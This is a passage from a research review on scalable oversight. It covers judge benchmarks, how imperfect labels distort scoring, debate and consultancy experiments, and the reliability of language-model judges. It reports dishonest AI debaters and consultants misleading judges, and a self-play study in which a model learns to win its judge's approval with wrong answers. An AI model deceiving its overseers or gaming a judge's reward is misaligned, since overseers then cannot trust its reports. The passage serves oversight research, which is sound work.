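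Baig and colleagues then asked 19 models to choose between the proposals in each pair. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort. Scores for the others were as low as about 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. Some models changed their answers depending on which proposal came first. They also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its motivating question, despite instructions not to focus on that.

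None of the 19 models came close to the 77% estimated for experts, but Opus 5.5, which was not among them, beat the expert baseline on TasteVal. One test measures how well a model judges which proposal is better, and the other measures how well it makes progress on a given problem. The tests also use different models and different kinds of label, and any of these differences could explain the contrasting results.

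### What 92 pairs can resolve

A judge that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Fable 5's score of 60% is at the edge of that range, but the best of the 19 models tested would have scored close to 60% on average even if all of them had guessed independently.

Other evidence also suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. It also agreed with 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it agreed with the labels on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Such a low score suggests a systematic error, which may have occurred because the models paid too much attention to the question. When Baig and colleagues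 removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those pairs.

However, all these results come from just 50 proposals. A labeler's mistake about one proposal can affect up to ten pairs, so the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 unrelated comparisons would. The experts' 77% is also uncertain. It is based on the 85 pairs that did not end in a tie, and it could have been between 70% and 82% if the team had discarded different pairs when limiting repeat appearances. A more conventional comparison, using only researchers who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

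The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is probably real if 77% is about right, but a ten-point gap could easily be chance if the true figure is 70%. The comparison also favors the experts, who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models worked alone. Small differences between models mean very little, and a score just below 50% is no more informative than one just above it. Only a score below about 40% would be hard to attribute to chance, and it would suggest that the model consistently favored what the researchers disliked.

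### Scoring a judge with imperfect labels

More pairs would reduce the effect of luck, but they would not correct mistakes in the labels. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, one of them correct. The gold label is right with probability *q* and the judge is right with probability *a*. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

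measured accuracy = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

With labels that are 85% accurate, a judge that is right 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 71%, and a perfect judge scores only 85%. The judges are still ranked correctly, but the ten-point difference between the first two shrinks to seven.

This makes the better judge harder to identify. With perfect labels, an experimenter would need to test each judge on about 200 separate questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the usual 5% significance level. With labels that are 85% accurate, the experimenter would need about 600.

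The same formula gives a rough estimate of label quality on TASTE. If the researchers who supplied the labels and those who checked them were equally accurate and made independent errors, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87% on TASTE, and Fable 5's score of 60% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 64%. The unfiltered preferences, with 53% agreement, would be about 62% accurate. If they were used as labels, a ten-point difference in true accuracy between judges would shrink to a difference of about two and a half points in their scores.

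People who work in the same field are likely to share some mistakes, so agreement alone doesn't show how accurate they are. Two researchers who are each right on only 70% of pairs would still agree on 77% if both were wrong about the same 18.5%. They would agree about as often if each were right on 87% and their mistakes were independent.

Shared errors between a judge and the labelers are more serious, because they can reverse the ranking of judges. In general, measured accuracy equals *a* + *q* − 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is the share of questions on which the judge and the label are both wrong. Suppose that 150 labels out of 1,000 are wrong:

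| Judge's true accuracy | Judge also wrong on the 150 mislabeled questions | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent errors | 15 | 78% |
| 80%, independent errors | 30 | 71% |
| 80%, many shared errors | 90 | 83% |
| 80%, all label errors shared | 150 | 95% |

A judge that is right 80% of the time can therefore appear much better than one that is right 90% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same people would only make the experimenter more confident in the wrong ranking.

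A model can pick up the labelers' errors by learning their habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This could raise a model's score on TASTE without improving its judgment, especially since one person supplied 38 of the labels. The experts may also share some of the labelers' errors, because they come from the same research community, and this may explain part of their lead over the models.

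The performance gap recovered (PGR) is less sensitive to independent label errors. They shrink the distances between the floor, the result and the ceiling by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. For example, if the labels are 85% accurate, true scores of 60%, 72% and 80% are measured as 57%, 65.4% and 71%, and the PGR is still 0.6. But the ceiling model usually trains on the same kind of labels used for scoring, so it can learn the labelers' systematic errors. If this raises its measured score from 71% to 85%, the PGR falls to 0.3 even though the oversight method performs no worse. Weak-to-strong training could then appear less effective on chat preferences than on mathematics only because the chat labels are less accurate.

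## Debate experiments on questions with known answers

Most researchers who study debate avoid these labeling problems by using questions with known answers. In the simplest experiments, two debaters argue, a judge gives a verdict, and the experimenters count how often the judge is right. No model learns from the verdicts, so the results show how much debate helps a judge, but not what models would do if they were trained to win the judge's approval.

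### Judges who cannot see the text

Debate had its first successes on reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater defended one. The debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Nineteen people took part, including twelve from New York University's debate team.

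Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a consultancy, one person defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge in 40% of cases. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a crucial passage that an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

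This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, largely because GPT-4 was a poor liar. In the consultancies, they were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Consultancy can therefore look safe only because the consultant is bad at deception.

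Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. To make a model more persuasive without training it, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model to choose the most convincing one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
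| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They also held a tournament between 20 debaters of differing skill. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater defending the right answer more than it helped the opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. If this pattern held generally, debate would become more reliable as models improved, as scalable oversight requires.

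However, the judge could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. A later Google DeepMind study points out that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges did better with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding the right passage.

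The judges were also looking for a fixed fact, the answer that the question's author had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues note that when a question was ambiguous, debaters and judges had to work out what its author probably had in mind. They caution that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. Their judges also had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, whereas judges usually do have strong opinions about questions of values.

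### Judges who see the whole problem

The DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. In three of its nine question sets, only the debaters could read an accompanying article. In five others, covering grade-school mathematics, formal logic, and general and scientific knowledge, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth set combined text with images. In the main experiments, all the debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models served as judges.

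Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were much less favorable:

| Judge | Debate with a hidden article | Debate on text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

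Even where debate helped, judges did better when they could read the article themselves. On questions with images, debate made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative judges, because Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, debate offered little or no benefit on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge.

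Human judges may benefit more from debate than model judges do. When Carro and colleagues ran debates about obscure scientific and technological developments, the accuracy of human judges rose from 41% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. The debaters knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so they could supply missing information even though they had no text hidden from the judges.

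### Why consultancy is an easy baseline to beat

In consultancy, the judge hears only the wrong side in half of cases, so it is unsurprising that hearing both sides works better. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is a poor measure of an oversight method. A judge that believed everything a mostly truthful model told it would be very accurate but would provide no oversight.

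The benchmark measures how much better a model does by telling the truth. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing a model argue for it, and gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 after hearing the model argue for that instead. The model then gains 20 percentage points by being honest. The benchmark's main score, the agent score difference, is twice this gain when experimenters use the Brier score, a standard way to grade probabilities.

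In a small test on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, the debaters were stronger than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, and some had a calculator. The reported scores imply that debaters did 68 to 71 points better when they were honest. The right answer would have had a 62-point advantage if a model were simply rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believed, and a 61-point advantage if it made a single argument with no opponent. In consultancy, where the judge could ask questions, the advantage was only 14 to 18 points. The conversation seemed to make the judge easier to manipulate, so beating consultancy is weak evidence that debate is useful. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also warn that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only where ground truth exists.

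A fairer comparison lets the model choose which answer to defend, as it would in normal use. When Kenton and colleagues did this, judges usually believed the consultant whether or not it had chosen correctly. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat less likely to accept correct choices but much more likely to reject wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and attributed 11 of the mistakes to the judge's faulty reasoning. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge sided with the opponent anyway. The researchers also read 12 failed debates on questions about common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited a reading that favored its answer. That kind of failure would probably be more common on tasks that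 rely heavily on judgment.

### Adding a critic on code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when objections change a judge's mind. In its version of debate, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees and explains why. After both argue further, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, there is no critic, and the proposer defends its solution. Neither condition forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, and the judge always sees the full problem and solution.

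The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, scored by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver studies pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right.

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones. The F1 score for right answers is twice the number of right answers the judge accepts, divided by the total it accepts plus the total that are right. The F1 score for wrong answers is the same calculation applied to the wrong answers the judge rejects, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The judge in the earlier example accepted 54 of 60 correct answers and 12 of 40 wrong ones. It scores 108/126 = 0.86 on right answers and 56/74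 = 0.76 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.81. A judge that accepted all 100 answers would score 0.38.

Debate clearly helped on three of the five pairings of debater and judge (a point here is 0.01 of macro-F1):

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
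| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |

The logic results are imprecise because there were few puzzles. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus pairing runs from 6 to 26 points. On the two pairings with no clear gain, the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about 3 to 5 points.

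In a comment on Elasky and colleagues' blog post, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 reading experiment, worried that macro-F1 would favor debate simply because judges agree with the speaker more often in consultancy. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 11 points on both logic pairings and 8 points on the larger Qwen pairing. Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not a real adversary, and called the method a "scaffolded grader". If he is right, Elasky and colleagues' results are better evidence for independent critiques than for debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it.

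Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers, the error that does the most harm in training. The false-positive rate, calculated from the published counts, fell from 49% to 22% for the Gemini pairing, from 70% to 47% for Opus and from 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pairing. Judges in these successful cases still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers.

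### What made the critic useful

Debate helped in only three of the five pairings, although in all five the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, as models often are. According to Elasky and colleagues, those three differed from the others in that the critic recognized right and wrong solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

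One programming problem, "Construct a tree", shows how a critic can help. The program must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The total is smallest when every other node connects directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of size 1, for a total of 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, so with three nodes it would try to build a tree with a total of 3, even though the minimum is 5.

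Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out itself in a short derivation, tried the program on three nodes with a requested total of 3, and rejected it.

The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity on another problem. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was zero. The critic identified this case, but the judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

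To see how common such behavior was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, but no person checked its reviews. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate was 82% in consultancy and 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it was 67% in consultancy and 53% in debate.

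The review in that comparison covered only correct verdicts, so it cannot show what judges do when the critic is wrong. The researchers' later analysis suggests that judges often follow the critic anyway. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues concluded that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

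The error rates also suggest that judges mostly adopt the critic's opinion. Critics endorsed about 22% of wrong answers in the Gemini pairing, 51% in the Opus pairing and 27% in the larger Qwen pairing, close to the judges' false-positive rates of 22%, 47% and 33%. If judges do mostly follow the critic, debate cannot make them much more reliable than the critic. In every pairing, the critic and the judge also came from the same family of models, so they may have shared blind spots.

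The two proposed conditions are also hard to separate, because both held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two. The successful pairings also used the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis supported by five cases.

### A better judge needs less help

For the larger Qwen pairing, the researchers repeated the judging with a stronger judge and with a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to be skeptical of the proposer and to build its own test of the program, which sometimes backfired. In one case, the judge invented a bug in a correct program and overruled both the proposer and the critic.

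| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 points |

Debate scored about the same each time, while consultancy improved. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, debate's remaining gain over consultancy could have been due to chance. About half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the judge perform worse without a critic, so reporting only that gain would have made debate look about twice as useful. But giving the judge a second, independent consultant did not close the gap, so the critic contributed more than extra text.

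Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the whole debate or only the solution and this message. Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that longer debates did not help. In debate theory, by contrast, the judge's extra power comes from many rounds that narrow the dispute. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that their problems may have been too simple to need more than a few rounds. None of these experiments shows that a long debate can settle a question that a single critique cannot.

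### Mathematics and faulty answer keys

A critic can expose errors in the answer key as well as in the solution. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate raised the judge's false-positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the solution. They traced the increase to faulty tasks. One task was to generate a series of dates from a start date to an end date, including both. January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge's approval was counted as a false positive.

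An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable interpretation. Such ambiguity is much harder to remove from tasks that rely on judgment, so debate could appear to fail there because the judge had good reasons to disagree with the gold label.

Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out of their main experiments because a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. In one trial debate, the critic approved a proof-like argument without checking its most important step, and the final number happened to be right. The researchers suspected that models were remembering answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months. As they report in an early version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.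 If a critic exposes such a step and the judge rejects the solution, the judge is marked wrong even though the flaw is real.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote the post and added mathematics anyway, with between 721 and 745 olympiad-level problems for each pairing. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
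| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first two pairings, bringing the total across code, logic and mathematics to five successes out of eight. But consultancy was the worst of the four methods in every row, because hearing the proposer defend its solution made judges more likely to accept wrong answers. Compared with a judge who saw only the solution, full debate gained 5 points in the first pairing, made no difference in the second and lost 5 points in the third. For the successes on code and logic, the gains over such a judge were much larger, at 15 to 19 points.

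For the gpt-oss pairing, debate also outperformed consultancy on mathematics but not on code, so success on one checkable task does not guarantee success on another, even with the same models.

### Objections a judge can check

Debate worked best in these experiments when the critic could turn a large judgment into a small claim that the judge could test, such as the minimum total for a tree. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could do the same for research proposals by pointing out a hidden causal assumption or a confounding factor. They "hypothesize, but do not show" that this would work, and leave judgment-heavy tasks to future research. Bowkis and colleagues object that the smaller questions in research often still call for judgment. Research may therefore be a harder case than programming, where one failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong.

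Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test a critic and judge on a small labeled sample of the intended task before relying on them. Developers would measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge, then read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They could still read transcripts on a judgment-heavy task, but they would need trustworthy labels to find out whether the critic was usually right.

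## Language-model judges that cannot work out the answer themselves

In the debate experiments, a critic could help a judge assess solutions to puzzles that the judge rarely solved alone. Developers also use model judges without a critic, and would like to use them on work the judges could not have done themselves. Whether developers can trust the verdicts depends on how much a judge's ability to check an answer relies on its ability to find one.

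### Accuracy on questions the judge gets wrong

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 1,200 model answers, including answers to a new set of finance questions. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, language-model judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves, but agreed with the human annotators far more often when they had a good reference answer written by a person.

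Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 judge models answer each question and mark weaker models' answers to it. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score for identifying right answers was 0.89 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.33 on the others. All 11 judges showed a gap of this kind.

Part of that gap arises because F1 for right answers falls when right answers are scarce, and weaker models seldom correctly answer questions that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, its F1 is 0.91. If only 20 are right, its F1 is 0.58, although its acceptance rates are the same. When Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the answer under review was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and correctly judging an answer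 to it was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and task, and it never exceeded 0.5.

Judges sometimes approved wrong answers even to questions they could answer correctly. On MMLU Pro, strong judges such as Llama 3.1 405B rejected only about 60% of wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Every judge also leaned toward approval. Averaged over all tasks, the share of answers the judges called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

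Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer as a reference. This raised the correlation between how well models answered and how well they judged by about 0.35 on average. A stronger correlation helps only if the judge's answers are good. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong can reject a correct one because the two differ.

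### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

These studies leave the answers fixed, but a model in training learns to write whatever its judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge its own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and marked them without seeing the correct answer. Training then favored the accepted answers over the rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems and used the answer key only to count errors.

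During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Out of every 1,000 answers, the judge accepted 716 before training, about 515 of them wrong. After training it accepted 938, but only 202 of the 1,000 were right, so at least 736 of the accepted answers were wrong. In a control run, Zhou rewarded the model for matching the answer key instead of for winning the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the problem came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training algorithm.

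The new errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three approving | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run of three. Across all three, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors in the best run had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47%, so it failed mostly because each judge was easily fooled, and less because their mistakes overlapped. Using the panel as the reward raised its acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. It also raised acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that reward, from 56% to 85%.

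Zhou ran self-play five times with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge. The pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

### How far approval can outrun accuracy

A judge accepts some answers because they are right and others because it misses the error. If the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

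Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between the judge's approval and the truth:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before self-play, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a false-negative rate of about 0.036. The gap between the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were correct was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. At that accuracy, the gap could be at most 1 − 0.209, or 0.79, if the judge accepted every answer. Self-play raised the gap to 0.74.

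No experiment could falsify this bound, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. The substantive finding is how close two rounds of training came to the limit. The bound also shows that the most exposed tasks are those the model usually gets wrong.

Accuracy on these easy problems was only 0.20 because Zhou turned off the model's reasoning and had it return just an answer and brief working. On a related set of problems where the model could reason, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16. The gap after self-play was 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers, so reasoning helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong answers.

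Suppressing reasoning was a way to imitate tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and programming is a less artificial case. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, wrote programs that passed hidden tests about 27% of the time, but when it judged those programs, its approval rate was 20 percentage points higher. Zhou then took 16 attempts at each problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. This selection, which involved no training, raised the pass rate only to 29% but widened the gap between approval and pass rates to 59 points.

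### Making the judge answer first

When told to solve each problem itself and reject doubtful answers, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted its verdict as approval only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer it was checking throughout. Hiding that answer worked about as well.

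Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems on its own. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. A rate of 72% means that the answer the judge was shown influenced its own answer. People can be influenced in the same way. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a machine's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

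When used as a training reward over two rounds of self-play, the stricter check accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

Some of the benefit may come from longer reasoning rather than from committing to an answer first. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model that solved the problems blind could reason for up to 2,048. A more serious limitation is that the judge was better at the task than the model it supervised, because that model could not reason. Scalable oversight is meant for cases where the supervised model is better than the judge. If a judge can already solve 93% of the problems, developers could train the model on the judge's answers.

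Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps much less when the judge is weak. A judge that solves 30% of problems, independently of which ones the model solves, would reject about 70% of the model's right answers because they differ from its own. Comparing answers is also less exact when correct answers can take many forms. On the programming problems, the judge had to commit to an outline of an algorithm or a full program before deciding whether the other program was correct. With the best of 16 attempts, committing first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it raised the gap from 59 to 64 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one, so a substantial gap remained even for judges that could solve more of the problems.

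### Proofs, physics problems and essays

A proof has no final number to match, so the judge has to follow the argument. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large differences most. The two experts' agreement was 0.76, and the best model reached 0.53 when given only the problem and the solution.

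Adding a reference solution and a marking scheme raised agreement by 0.06 on average, but agreement stayed below 0.70 for every model. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues note that new theorems and open-ended scientific work rarely come with a marking scheme.

Giving judges a reference proof and a rubric does not eliminate false positives either. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave both to three inexpensive models and accepted a proof only if all three approved it. Human graders had still failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. A judge can also match experts' overall pass rate while misidentifying why answers fail. In *GTBench* (2026), a test on graph theory, a model judge passed 82% of GPT-5's graduate-level answers and human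 experts passed 81%. But on one topic, the judge attributed failures to the wrong choice of algorithm, while the experts attributed them to made-up claims, perhaps because the judge missed subtle errors in definitions.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared several kinds of work from one subject. They measured how well up to five models ranked the work in the same order as human markers, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship:

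| Format | No solution or guidance | With a solution or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 0.70 | Not tested |
| School and textbook questions | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Scientific plots | 0.84 to 0.91 | Not tested |
| Essays | 0.09 | −0.04 |

The plot scores are for three individual models, and the other scores are for the average mark of all five. For the exam and textbook questions, the judges marked answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker models.

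Judges made mistakes even on simple physics. On a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, all five judges gave full marks to an answer that counted the weight of the water but left out the air pressing down on the water. There were 13 such cases when the judges had no solution to consult. Giving them one cut that number to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five marked as worthless rose from 9 to 12, because some judges rejected answers that were worded or rounded differently from the solution.

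The essay result is weaker evidence than it appears that judges fail without an answer key, because the human marks were nearly useless as a standard. Marks from pairs of human markers correlated at only 0.054. If their errors were independent, the average of five markers would correlate at about 0.47 with the essays' true quality, so a perfect judge could score no higher than that. With only 55 scripts, the judges' true score could lie anywhere from −0.17 to 0.34. They probably did worse than a perfect judge would have, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

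Showing the judges marked essays cut their average error from 13.4 to 3.2 marks out of 100, less than the typical difference of 6.8 between human markers. But the judges still could not rank essays as the human markers did. They had learned to give marks close to the average, which a developer who looked only at the size of the errors would have mistaken for better judgment.

Results on other kinds of writing are mixed. On German legal cases, *BenGER* (2026) found that a model judge's grades correlated with human graders' at 0.76 for 30 human-written solutions and 0.64 for 15 model-written ones. These solutions apply legal rules to the facts of a case, which may give a judge more to check than an essay does. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which studied the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, found that a model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'.

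### What could replace a committed answer

Zhou suggests that a judge of open-ended work could commit to a rubric, or to tests that a computer can run, before reading the work, though Zhou has not tried either. That would stop the judge from adjusting its criteria to suit what it read. But the limit on false positives would no longer apply, because many bad essays could satisfy the same rubric, whereas a wrong number passes only if the judge makes the same mistake.

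The judge could instead write its own essay or research plan and use it as a reference. Evidence on whether references help with open-ended work is mixed. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of model writing, compared a judge's preferences among texts with the ratings of 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing. A high-quality reference text improved the judge's agreement with the annotators more than any other part of its instructions.

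*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, found the opposite for news summaries. When a judge could see the original article, a larger share of its complaints about a summary pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. A judge that can see its own research plan might likewise mark down a sound plan that takes a different approach.

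Reference answers also fail when judges do not follow them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 judges to mark by the reference. With randomly chosen replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in marking by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased it to 66. Overruling an absurd reference may be sensible, but the same habit would lead a judge to reject an expert's correct answer when that answer contradicted the judge's own misconception.

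In the physics experiment, by contrast, judges often deferred to a false solution. Their average error on school and textbook questions rose from 13% of the available marks with no solution to 32% with a false one. Judges may be harder to sway on facts they remember than on results they would have to calculate. Lee and colleagues similarly found smaller drops on facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned well. On research questions beyond its knowledge, a judge might therefore adopt any errors in the reference.

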